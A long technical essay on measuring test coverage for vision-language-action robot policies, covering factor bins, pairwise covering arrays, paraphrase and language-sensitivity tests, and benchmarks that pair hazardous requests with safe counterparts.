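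A factor can also be too broad. The "layout" factor in LIBERO-Plus combines adding distractors with moving the target object. Fei and colleagues separated the two and found that, for five of their models, adding distractors reduced success only slightly, while moving the target reduced it sharply. The average 30-point drop for layout therefore describes neither change well. The effect of distractors also varies between policies. *RoboLab* (2026) found that success fell for most policies as the number of objects grew, although π0.5 still completed some tasks in heavy clutter.

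Suppose the kitchen arm fails whenever the mug is in a strip 3 cm wide along the left edge of one zone. The strip is a tenth of the zone, so a rollout with the mug at a random point in the zone has a 90% chance of missing it, and there is a 35% chance that ten such rollouts all miss it.

Before fixing the bins, the tester can run a sensitivity study to find where success changes. She holds nine factors at a standard setting, moves the tenth in small steps and repeats the rollout several times at each step. She puts a bin edge where success changes and can merge bins where it stays level. Ten rollouts per step can reveal a sharp change but not a gradual one, because a measured success rate near 50% then has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. With 50 rollouts, the margin is 14 points. Changing one factor at a time lets the tester attribute a change in success to that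 factor. The visual levels in *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* combine brightness, noise and image shifts, and the stronger ones add square masks, so a failure at any of these levels can't be traced to one cause.

A statistical model can make better use of a small number of real trials. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three tasks on a real robot with 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera views. One of their models, a Gaussian process, predicts the score in untested settings from the scores nearby. It learns a length scale ℓ for each factor, which measures how far one can move along the factor before the scores stop resembling each other. If two settings differ by a distance d in one factor only, the model gives their scores a correlation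 of

exp(−d²/ℓ²)

Liao and colleagues use this to choose the next trial, but it can also suggest a bin width. If the tester wants any two points in a bin to have a correlation of at least 0.9 along each factor, the bin can be at most 0.32ℓ wide. The tester should state this choice of 0.9. For object position, a length scale of 25 cm limits the bin width to about 8 cm. The kitchen bench would then need 12 × 8 = 96 zones instead of nine, and the full product would grow to about 119 million cells. Because the model uses one length scale for the whole range, it can smooth over a sudden failure like the 3 cm strip, so the tester still needs to sweep in small steps near the edges of the bench.

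Bin edges belong wherever the correct action changes, as well as wherever the policy's success changes. The usual rule, merging bins when behaviour stays the same, can hide a policy that ignores an input. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success barely changed on one of LIBERO's four task suites. When they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, models tended to carry out the original task, and success fell almost to zero. Under the usual rule, a tester would conclude that the instruction needs only one bin, even though it should change what the policy does.

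Single-factor sweeps also miss failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) found that policies struggled with familiar objects in familiar locations when the pairing was new. Fei and colleagues measured such interactions for pairs drawn from six perturbations, with 2,000 trials per condition. If, for example, a camera shift alone preserves 60% of the original success and poor light alone preserves 90%, independent effects would leave 54% when both occur. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than independent effects would predict. Covering arrays can test such interactions without running every possible combination of factor values.

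### Factors nobody thought to name

A factor missing from the list either stays constant during testing or varies without anyone recording it. If it stays constant, the tests cannot show whether it affects the policy. For example, a laboratory with one bench tests only one bench height. The coverage figure is the same whether or not the policy works at other heights, so a failure at those heights first appears after deployment, such as in a customer's kitchen.

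If an unlisted factor varies, it makes results in the same cell inconsistent, which can reveal that the factor exists. Suppose a policy succeeds ten times out of ten in a cell on Monday and four times out of ten in the same cell on Thursday. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred such comparisons. Someone might have cleaned the lens or replaced the sponge. An easy way to look for such factors is to repeat a few cells on different days, with different people setting up the scene. Keeping the full camera recordings and joint readings lets the tester check old rollouts for a suspected factor.

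Candidate factors can also come from other people's lists, and the 22 axes are a good checklist. They are drawn from challenges in earlier research, and Gao and colleagues expect that others will need to add to them. Failures during deployment can also suggest factors if someone investigates them.

Adding a factor to the list immediately changes the coverage figure. If the tester adds bench height with three values, the kitchen example grows to 33,592,320 cells. Her earlier rollouts all used one height, so her coverage falls to a third of what it was.

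### Checking the domain in service

A deployed robot has to recognise when a scene lies outside the declared domain so that it can stop or ask for help. Wang and colleagues mention uncertainty estimation and safety monitoring as possible tools, but say it is unclear how much they would help with VLA policies. For named factors, a simpler approach is to measure each one and compare it with its declared range.

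How well this works depends on the factor. Joint sensors measure the arm's start posture, and a cheap light meter measures the lighting. A printed marker fixed to the bench can reveal a displaced camera. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view and hangs one metre above the bench, each pixel of a 224-pixel image spans about 5 mm, so a sideways camera shift of 1 cm moves the marker by only two pixels. The check should therefore use the camera's full resolution, even if the policy receives a smaller image.

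Objects are harder to check. A classifier trained on the 12 target objects may label an unfamiliar jug as a mug, so the check passes when it should fail. The robot can measure an object's weight only after lifting it, so some checks have to continue during the rollout. False alarms also add up. If ten independent checks each raise a false alarm in 1% of tasks, they would interrupt almost 10% of all tasks, and the owner might be tempted to switch them off.

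These checks can't detect a change in a factor that nobody named. They also test each factor separately, so a scene can pass all ten checks even if its combination of values never appeared in a test. The robot could check whether its current cell was tested, but 1,000 rollouts reach at most 0.009% of the kitchen grid, so it would have to stop almost every time.

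## Covering combinations of factors with few tests

The kitchen grid has more than 11 million cells, far too many to run a rollout in each. A tester can instead try every pair of values from different factors at least once, such as every object at every light level. This may take little more than a hundred tests, because each rollout sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs.

Engineers call this pairwise or 2-way coverage. A t-way combination is a choice of values for t of the factors, and t-way coverage is the share of all possible t-way combinations that appear in a test set. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

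CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Here Uᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that can occur, Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in the data D, and the bars denote the number of items in a set. If t is 1, the formula only measures whether each value appears somewhere in the data, and if t equals the number of factors, it measures the coverage of full cells. A covering array is a list of tests with 100% t-way coverage, ideally as short as possible.

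### A covering array by hand

If the bench has only three factors with two values each (dim or bright light, a mug or a sponge, and an arm that starts folded or raised), there are eight full combinations and 12 value pairs. An array of four tests covers every pair. Each combination of light and object needs its own test: dim light with the mug in test 1, dim light with the sponge in test 2, bright light with the mug in test 3, and bright light with the sponge in test 4. If the arm starts folded in test 1, it must start raised in test 2 to pair that posture with dim light, and raised in test 3 to pair it with the mug. The arm must then start folded in test 4, because bright light has not yet been paired with the folded arm.

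| Test | Light | Object | Start posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dim | mug | folded |
| 2 | dim | sponge | raised |
| 3 | bright | mug | raised |
| 4 | bright | sponge | folded |

Each test contains three pairs, so the four tests cover all 12 pairs exactly once. But they include only half of the eight full combinations. If the policy fails only when it reaches for a mug in dim light from the raised posture, it will pass all four tests.

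The saving in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Six tests can cover every pair of values of ten two-valued factors, which have 1,024 full combinations. An array needs at least one test for each combination of values of the t factors with the most values, but above that minimum its size grows slowly as the tester adds factors. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of 20 factors with ten values each, where covering every pair takes at least 100 tests and one tool produced an array of 180.

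Testers can also calculate the t-way coverage of tests they already have. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei did this in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* for 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had prepared the tests carefully but had not designed them to cover combinations. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests contained every combination of values. The two variables with the most values have six each, so a covering array for all pairs would need at least 36 tests, and probably not many more.

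The measure behind that 82% is stricter than CC², because it counts a pair of variables only if the tests contain all of its value pairs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also give an example with four tests of four two-valued variables. Only two of the six variable pairs are complete, which gives 33% on the stricter measure. But the tests contain at least half of the value pairs for each of the other four, so CC² is at least 16 out of 24, or 67%. Anyone reporting "pairwise coverage" therefore has to specify whether the percentage is of variable pairs or value pairs.

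### The evidence from software faults

Pairwise testing works well if most failures need only one or two conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gathered evidence on this for conventional software between 1999 and 2004. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data. A single value triggered 67% of the faults, one or two values triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98%.

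Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and no flaw took more than four conditions to trigger. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations where strong assurance matters.

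The medical study began with 342 recalls, but only 109 reports had enough detail to count the conditions, and people may describe complicated failures least clearly. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence from six studies "certainly not conclusive" and notes that one of them used errors that researchers had planted. Results also varied within the expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human help on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission. Tests of all pairs found over 80% of the flaws in its planning, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

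The rule is harder to apply to robot policies because it likely stems from the conditions programmers write in code. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019) compares the fault data with 7,685 conditions from the "if" and "while" statements of avionics software. The number of variables per condition has a similar distribution to the number of variables involved in each fault. This makes sense because a condition such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2" can introduce a fault that depends on both variables. A VLA policy doesn't contain such hand-written conditions, so the case for pairwise testing of robots needs its own evidence.

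### The cost for the kitchen bench

The ten kitchen factors have 1,374 value pairs. Covering them takes at least 108 tests, because each of the 12 objects has to appear in each of the nine positions. Three-way coverage takes at least 648 tests, because each of those 108 combinations has to be tested with each of six containers. The last column of the table includes repeats.

| Goal | Combinations to cover | Fewest possible tests | Rollouts with 299 per test |
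|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,374 | 108 | 32,292 |
| Every triple | 19,492 | 648 | 193,752 |
| Every full cell | 11,197,440 | 11,197,440 | about 3.3 billion |

Repeats matter because a policy may succeed in a cell on one attempt and fail on the next. If one pair of values lowers the success rate from 95% to 50%, a single rollout with that pair still has an even chance of success, and about five of the 108 tests would fail even without the pair's effect. Cody and colleagues likewise point out that testing each combination once may not be enough in machine learning generally.

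If a rollout fails with probability p, the chance that n rollouts all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299. The tester therefore needs 299 failure-free rollouts to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one row of the array is below 1%. For all 108 rows, she needs 32,292. At the average simulation time in VLATest, one simulator would take just over a week. A real arm that needed a minute per rollout would have to run continuously for 22 days. Ten failure-free rollouts per row would take far less time, but at the same confidence level they only show that the failure rate is below 26%.

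Even 299 rollouts per row don't give 95% confidence in the whole table, because each of the 108 claims has its own chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. To be 95% confident in all the claims at once, the tester can divide the permitted 5% error by 108, which raises the requirement to 764 rollouts per row, or 82,512 in total.

A tester can use far fewer rollouts if she makes claims about pairs rather than rows. In a 108-row array, each combination of object and position appears in only one row, but each of the nine combinations of camera offset and start posture appears in about 12. With 25 rollouts per row, or 2,700 in total, each camera-posture combination gets about 300. If all the rollouts succeed, she can claim an average failure rate below 1% for each camera-posture combination, but only a rate below 12% for each combination of object and position. The 1% figure is an average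 over about 12 rows, so it could hide one bad row.

The repeated runs also have to differ from one another, because a deterministic simulator gives the same result for all 299 runs if they start identically. For each run, the tester should draw a new position within the zone and a new light level within the band. This variation also makes the runs more likely to hit a narrow problem area inside a cell.

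When a row fails, any of its 45 pairs could be responsible. With ordinary software, a tester can rule out the pairs that also appear in successful rows. This is risky for a policy that sometimes succeeds by luck, so it is safer to rerun the failed row several times and change one factor at a time.

### Pairwise instructions for four VLA policies

Darwish and colleagues gave four VLA policies 87 new instructions from a pairwise suite of 90, which was reduced from 234 candidates. The factors are the action, the object and the destination. The objects include fixed items and moving parts such as drawers.

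An LLM labelled 24 of the 87 instructions as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous. Human reviewers who couldn't see the labels agreed in 74 cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether "put X in Y" makes sense when Y isn't a container.

The four policies completed all ten benchmark tasks but none of the 24 feasible new ones. In 43 of its 87 runs, OpenVLA instead carried out or visibly attempted a benchmark task it had learned in training. For example, when instructions mentioned the plate, it handled the bowl, as in "put the bowl on the plate". Thirteen runs created hazards that the instructions didn't call for. The robot knocked over a wine bottle three times, and when told to put the rack in the stove, it switched the stove on and left it.

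These results are strong evidence that success on a benchmark can be a poor predictor of performance on new instructions. They only weakly support pairwise testing, because if a policy fails every new instruction, any handful of them will reveal the problem. The suite also can't show which pairs cause the failures, because there are no successes to compare them with.

A pair that appears only in infeasible instructions counts as covered, even though the policy could not complete a task with it in any rollout. A tester can avoid this by removing impossible combinations before building the array.

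Darwish and colleagues describe how to add object positions and orientations to the array as further factors. They call this extension straightforward but did not test it. All 87 instructions used the same simulated scene with the objects in fixed places, and execution was deterministic. The suite therefore covers pairs of words but provides no evidence about how an instruction interacts with light, camera angle or layout.

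Because no finite suite can cover every instruction, the researchers also built OGAM, a monitor that runs while the robot works. It tracks which objects influence the policy's actions, compares the pattern with that of a successful run, and stops the robot if the two differ for three seconds. On reworded benchmark tasks, it stopped 87% to 100% of the failing runs, depending on the policy, and 3% to 5% of the successful ones. Most of the failures it did not catch were physical ones, in which the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

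### Pairs in the training data

Covering arrays can also help a developer decide which demonstrations to record. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons. From the 64 possible tasks, they chose 16 that include every object-container, object-button and container-button pair exactly once.

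A policy trained on only those 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of its attempts at the other 48, while a policy trained on all 64 succeeded in 78.6% overall. Among policies trained on less complete sets of equal size, performance on an unseen task was generally better if the training data contained more of the task's three pairs.

Covering each value once was far from enough. A policy trained on just four tasks, which together included every object, container and button, succeeded in 0.4% of its attempts at the other 60. After the policy received one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, the figure rose to 54.7%. This second figure does not measure performance on unseen tasks, since the policy had now seen each one once. The increase suggests, however, that the policy already had the necessary skills but had not learned which ones a new instruction required.

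Which pairs matter depends on the task. In another experiment, the robot had to place two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second container. The right place for the first object therefore depended on a later part of the instruction. The researchers kept the number of training tasks at 12 and varied how many combinations of first object and second container those tasks included. With more combinations, the policy did better on unseen tasks and put the first object in the forbidden container less often.

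It is unclear how far this carries over to VLA policies, because Wang, Wu and colleagues trained their policies from scratch on top of a fixed image encoder. They name pretrained VLA models as a next step. In a further test with human demonstrations, which used nine of 27 tasks, the policy succeeded in about 13% of attempts at the unseen tasks and 12% at the trained ones. Both rates are so low that it is hard to conclude much from their similarity.

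### Comparing training and test data

If a policy copes better with pairs it has met before, a tester will want to know which pairs in her tests are missing from the training data. Set-difference combinatorial coverage measures this. For test data T and training data S, Cody and colleagues define it as

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

The numerator counts the t-way combinations that appear in T but not in S. The result is 0 if the training data contain all the test combinations and 1 if they contain none. Suppose the training data consist of the four rows of the small array above, and the only test is a mug in dim light with a raised arm. All three of its pairs occur in training, so the 2-way difference is 0, but the triple doesn't, so the 3-way difference is 1. Unlike CCᵗ, this measure doesn't need a list of everything that could occur.

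Cody and colleagues tried the 2-way version on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by training a classifier on upright digits and testing it on rotated ones. Each image had four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, the density of the ink, and the image's region in a learned feature space. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% on images whose pairs of factor values all occurred in training and 18% on the others. At 90 degrees, the figures were 21% and 9%. The classifier therefore did worse on images with a missing pair, but at both angles it also misclassified more than half of the images with no missing pairs.

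The overall score was less useful as a warning. As the rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of test pairs missing from training stayed between 5% and 10%. The correlation that the researchers report comes from the share of training pairs missing from the test images, which rose from 4% to 28%. Even this correlation was absent in initial experiments without the learned feature region, because the loop and ink factors hardly change when a digit is rotated. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) uses the same measure and looks for learned features that make it a better predictor of errors.

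For a robot developer, recording only the missing combinations may not be the best response to a high score. In the MNIST experiments, additional training on only the images with missing pairs did not improve accuracy on digits rotated by 60 degrees or more. Sampling more broadly from the regions around those images worked better.

### How the choice of factors changes the guarantee

Two testers can both claim complete pairwise coverage of the same inputs after running very different numbers of tests. Wan and Wang (2026) show this in *M3-Test* with visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about photographs. They altered the photographs in five ways, such as blur, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gives 20 altered photographs and 20 altered wordings for each question, or 400 combinations.

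If the tester treats the altered photograph and the altered wording as two factors with 20 values each, pairwise coverage takes all 400 tests. If she instead treats the kind and strength of each change as separate factors, she has four factors, and 25 tests are enough. Those 25 tests will combine blur with typing errors at some strength of each, but they may not combine slight blur with severe typing errors.

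Wan and Wang ran all 400 combinations for 1,500 questions, so they could check what a smaller set of tests would miss. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and after each of the 40 single changes. Two Qwen models got 26% to 29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests. In one case, neither slight blur nor a mild spelling change affected the answer alone, but together they changed it from black to brown. The table shows the share of affected questions that different sets of 25 tests found.

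| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 designs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from three other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice, but even the best of the 64 designs found fewer affected questions than testing the strongest changes first. If one pair of values always made a question fail, every array would have caught it. The missed failures must therefore depend on at least three of the four factors, or on something other than those factors. Both are possible, because the misspellings affect different letters at each strength, and no factor records which word changed.

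The same choice arises with the 72 types of cup that differ in width, handle, material and height. Treating cup type as a single factor requires at least 72 tests with 72 cups, but 12 well-chosen cups can cover every pair of properties if the four properties are treated as separate factors. The 12 cups that covered 17% of the types can therefore reach 100% pairwise coverage. This is a weaker guarantee, because a wide glass cup with no handle may never appear in the tests even though each pair of those properties does.

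### Whether learned policies fail through small combinations

The main objection to using covering arrays for VLA policies is that nobody has established an interaction rule for these policies. A neural network combines all its inputs at once, so a failure could depend on a particular mixture of light, texture, pose and wording. The *M3-Test* results show that pairwise arrays miss some failures of vision-language models.

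A robot's closed loop may make this worse. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) describes how an early error in perception can shift the rest of the trajectory, and with it the later images. A failure may then depend on the order of events during the rollout, which an array of start settings doesn't control. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo similarly warned in 2004 that the approach may be less effective for real-time software that depends on sequences of events.

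Direct evidence from robots is still limited. The interaction tests by Fei and colleagues combined only two changes at a time, so they can't show how often a failure requires three. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) applies six changes (camera, lighting, sensor, robot pose, actuation and language) separately and then all together. It compares the combined success rate with the rate expected if the six effects were independent. A gap between the two rates would show that the changes interact, but not how many of them it takes to cause a typical failure.

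Li and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues later defended combinatorial testing by pointing to the correlation in their own MNIST results. This only partly answers the earlier finding, because Li and colleagues measured coverage of activity inside the network, and the MNIST correlation rests on seven rotation angles and one well-chosen factor.

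The other reply is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how failures arise. NIST (2022) argues that developers of autonomous systems have to measure whether their tests cover real-world conditions, and that existing statistical and structural measures are badly inadequate for this. A covering array at least includes every pair of listed values. A test set that never combines dim light with a glass has a gap, whether or not most failures involve pairs. Experiments by Wang, Wu and colleagues also suggest that pairs matter to learned policies, at least in training data.

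A missing pair is a good reason to run another test, but completing a pairwise array does not by itself justify stopping. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) used covering arrays to test simulated driving in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. They note that a fault may involve more factors than the array covers, so testers usually combine arrays with other methods, such as random testing.

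The tester can also require stronger coverage for the factors that worry her most. Camera offset, start posture and object position have only 3 × 3 × 9 = 81 combinations. In a 108-row array, each object position appears 12 times, which is enough for all nine combinations of camera offset and start posture. She may therefore be able to cover all 81 combinations without adding a row.

A tester can check whether the interaction rule holds for her own policy. After one pairwise array passes with enough repeats, she builds a second from different full combinations. The second array contains no new pairs, so if one of its rows fails consistently, the failure must depend on at least three listed factors or on a factor she left out.

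## Covering instructions given in free-form language

The kitchen grid has six values for the instruction, such as "plain command" or "spelling mistake". Six values are enough for a covering array, but users can phrase a request in countless ways and can also ask for things that the grid doesn't contain. To claim coverage of language, a tester needs a finer division, which starts by separating what the user asks for from how the user says it.

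### What users ask for and how they say it

A request has up to five parts: a verb, an object, a spatial relation, a place and a constraint. In "put the sponge in the sink without touching the glass", the constraint is "without touching the glass". The phrasing can vary in word choice, length, politeness, language, errors and directness. *A.D.A.M.O. (Agent for language-Driven Actions with Multimodal Observations)* (2026), a framework for controlling virtual humans, uses a similar division into actions, object references and spatial relations. It gives each part a score and ranks tasks by the total.

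Whether an instruction is feasible, ambiguous or hazardous also depends on the scene. Suppose the kitchen bench holds two mugs, a glass, a spoon, a sponge, an apple and an open milk carton. All six containers are within reach, and a phone is charging in the open drawer.

| Instruction | What the user asks for | How the user says it | In this scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the apple in the basket. | put, apple, in, basket | plain command | feasible |
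| 2. Could you pop the apple in the basket, please? | the same | polite question | feasible |
| 3. Put teh aple in the baskit. | the same | misspelt command | feasible |
| 4. Pon la manzana en la cesta. | the same | Spanish | feasible |
| 5. The apple belongs in the basket. | the same | hint | feasible |
| 6. Put the mug in the dish rack. | put, mug, in, dish rack | plain command | ambiguous, two mugs |
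| 7. Put the sponge in the sink without touching the glass. | put, sponge, in, sink, with a constraint | plain command | feasible |
| 8. Put the thing I stir my tea with in the drawer. | put, spoon, in, drawer | object described by its use | feasible |
| 9. Put the spatula in the crate. | put, spatula, in, crate | plain command | infeasible, no spatula |
| 10. Lay the milk carton on its side in the drawer. | lay, carton, in, drawer, with a constraint | plain command | hazardous, milk on a charging phone |

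These sentences contain six requests and six ways of speaking. They cover every value of both factors but only 10 of the 36 combinations, or 28%. For example, the hazardous request never appears as a hint.

Whether an instruction is ambiguous or hazardous can depend on the scene. Removing one mug makes sentence 6 unambiguous, and removing the phone and its charger makes sentence 10 messy rather than hazardous. To measure coverage of ambiguity or hazard, the tester therefore has to record the scene that goes with each sentence.

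### Ways to count instructions

"Put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" contain the same words but require different motions, so a measure of what users ask for should count them as two requests. It should also distinguish "on the plate" from "beside the plate", but it shouldn't count a request as new just because the user calls the same cup a "mug".

| Measure | Cup and plate swapped | "On" becomes "beside" | "Cup" becomes "mug" |
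|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of verb and direct object | new | not new | new, unless the labels merge the words |
| Grammatical templates such as "put the X on the Y" | not new | new | not new |
| Types of paraphrase | no type fits | no type fits | new |
| Spread in a sentence embedding | depends on the encoder | depends on the encoder | depends on the encoder |
| Ordered slots for verb, object, relation and place | new | new | not new, if the labels merge the words |

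Only the ordered slots give the right answer in all three cases, but someone has to fill them in for every sentence. The slots also don't record phrasing, so the tester needs a second count for that. Paraphrase types work well for this.

A more refined measure can still miss the swap. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, define the distance between an instruction and its paraphrase as

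PD = 1 − (S_K + S_T) / 2

S_K is the average similarity between each content word of the original and the most similar word in the paraphrase. S_T compares the grammar. It is 1 minus the ratio of the number of edits that turn one sentence's parse tree into the other's to the total number of nodes in both trees. The two cup-and-plate sentences have the same content words, so S_K is 1. Their trees are also identical, because the nodes carry parts of speech rather than words, so S_T is 1 and the distance is zero.

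This is harmless in the original study, which applies the formula only to sentences that are supposed to mean the same thing. But a tester who used the formula to find gaps in a test suite would treat the reversed request as a duplicate.

### How rewording affects success

LIBERO-Para is the most systematic test of rewording so far. It uses the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which all start from the same scene, so the policy can identify the task only from the instruction. Kim and colleagues reworded the action in ten ways, including synonyms, questions and hints, and the object in three. Either part can also stay unchanged, which gives 11 × 4 − 1 = 43 types of paraphrase after excluding the original instruction. The benchmark contains 4,092 sentences in total.

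All seven model configurations succeeded less often on the paraphrases. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the smallest drop, from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter had the largest, from 98.2% to 46.3%. Changing the object's name, such as from "stove" to "range", had the most effect, lowering success by 20 to 51 percentage points. Indirect phrasing also lowered average success, from 82.7% with the original action wording to about 48% with questions and hints. In 80% to 96% of the failures, the arm took a path far from the successful ones, which suggests that the policy misidentified the task rather than carrying out the right one badly.

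Other studies rank the types of rewording differently. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) told their paraphrase generator to preserve every reference to an object. Their paraphrases lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on LIBERO-Goal by about 10 points, compared with 33 in LIBERO-Para. The team also tested the original OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, where synonyms lowered the score by 15 points, typing errors and odd capitals by 29, and restructured sentences by 48.

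Kim and colleagues left out spelling mistakes, which can matter more than paraphrases. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 61% to 62% of runs at all three strengths of paraphrase, but its success rate fell from 61% to 42.5% as typing errors became more severe. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that the model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus came only fourth on LIBERO-Para, and concluded that a single language-robustness score depends heavily on how the testers altered the instructions.

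Generated paraphrases may also change the task by accident. An LLM judge had approved all the paraphrases that Li and colleagues used, but one of the researchers checked 240 of them and judged that 78 changed the task. Excluding these left every measured performance loss within its original margin of error. For a coverage claim, however, up to a third of the tests counted as "new phrasing" may be new requests.

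There is less evidence on other languages. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) reports that VLA policies handle linguistic variation much worse than the multilingual models they resemble. Failures under multilingual instructions concentrate at a few steps where the policy is most sensitive to language. These are presumably the steps where the robot must choose between objects or destinations, so tests in a scene with only one object could miss the problem. *Beyond English* (2026) also examines this multilingual gap.

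Training on varied phrasing helps more than training on more tasks. In LIBERO-Para, one version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four times as many tasks as another, yet its success rate fell slightly more when an object's name changed (51 points against 48). Li and colleagues instead trained OpenVLA on 210 phrasings of its ten existing LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Before this training, paraphrasing the instruction lowered success from 85.6% to 47.6%. Afterwards, the policy succeeded in 83.6% of runs with paraphrases, and in the same share of runs with phrasings withheld from training. A control policy that trained for as long on the original wording still lost 32 points when instructions were paraphrased. Developers should therefore report a dataset's coverage of tasks and of phrasings separately, since more of one doesn't make up for a lack of the other.

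### Policies that ignore the instruction

A policy can pass every rewording test by ignoring the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models' outputs stayed the same when researchers corrupted the instruction or replaced it with meaningless text. Testing such a policy with a hundred phrasings repeats the same test a hundred times, so language coverage measures variation in an input that the policy doesn't use.

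Swapping the instruction while keeping the scene fixed can detect this. Li and colleagues gave each policy the instruction for a different task but kept the original scene, start state and success check. If the policy still completes the original task, it didn't need the instruction. They define the language share as

(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

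The share of OpenVLA-OFT's success that depended on the instruction was 100% on LIBERO-Goal but only 2% on LIBERO-Object, where it fetched the correct item in 96% of runs even when the instruction named the wrong one. Each LIBERO-Object scene reveals its target, so the policy can rely on the image. For π0.5, the share ranged from 27% on LIBERO-Spatial to 100% on LIBERO-Goal, while for the original OpenVLA it was at least 97% on every suite. Whether a VLA policy ignores language therefore depends on both the policy and the task.

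These figures also affect how to interpret rewording tests. If a paraphrase does no more harm than a wrong instruction, it can't lower the score by more than the language share, which is about two points for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object. A small loss on that benchmark is therefore almost no evidence of whether the policy understands paraphrases, while the same loss on LIBERO-Goal would be good evidence that it does.

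On the kitchen bench, the tester could run the control as follows:

1. Set up a scene where two requests are feasible, such as putting the apple in the basket and the sponge in the sink.
2. Run both instructions from the same start state.
3. Record which object the arm approaches first and which of the two goals it achieves.
4. Repeat with other pairs of requests and other start states.

A policy that moves the apple for both requests is ignoring the instruction. A policy that moves neither object may have failed to interpret the request or to carry it out, so both requests have to be feasible. On LIBERO-Long, none of the wrong instructions was feasible, so the language share there partly reflects how a policy responds to an impossible request. If none of 59 swapped runs produces the old task, the tester can be 95% confident that the policy performs the old task in fewer than 5% of such runs.

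The first object a policy chooses is worth recording separately from whether it completes the task. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) found that when an instruction used a synonym for a landmark, the policy still chose the right object but completed the task less often. A success rate alone would make this look like a failure to understand the request.

Using a wrong instruction as a control doesn't require many rollouts. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests ten tasks from ten start states each, with the original instruction, a paraphrase and a wrong instruction, for a total of 300 runs. The paraphrase and the wrong instruction should be tested together because a good policy completes the original task when given the first but not the second. After the paraphrase training by Li and colleagues,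 OpenVLA completed the original task in only 2.8% of runs with a wrong instruction, so it had not become robust by ignoring language.

### Hazardous and infeasible requests

Infeasible requests need their own cells and definition of success. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) describes a search for diverse instructions that a robot fails to carry out, limited to tasks that are achievable in the current scene and within the scope of the robot's training. This limit makes each failure meaningful, but it excludes sentence 9 in the table, where the robot should stop or ask about the missing spatula.

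With hazardous requests, a clumsy policy can appear safe because it fails to complete the harmful task. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each hazardous task with safe versions that require similar motions. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray, and the hazardous task is to put it on a stovetop. A policy that completes the safe task but refuses the hazardous one has responded to the danger, while failure at both shows only that the policy can't place a power bank.

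The benchmark has 51 tasks in seven categories: food, property, chemical, privacy, fire, personal and electrical hazards. Chen and colleagues record three stages of each run. The policy attempts the task when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. It commits when the gripper or the object reaches a critical position that is hard to reverse, and it succeeds when it completes the task. A robot that carries the power bank to the stovetop and then drops it has committed, but an ordinary success check would record a harmless failure.

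In tests on ten pairs of safe and hazardous tasks, four policies trained only on safe demonstrations completed more of the hazardous tasks as they got better at the safe ones. In a pouring task involving electronics, for example, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 24% on the safe version and from 0% to 18% on the hazardous one. The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm.

Two attempted remedies had limits. A separate vision-language model that checked actions before the robot carried them out let through hazards it did not recognise. Policies trained on examples of refusal relied on superficial patterns when safe and hazardous cases looked or sounded alike.

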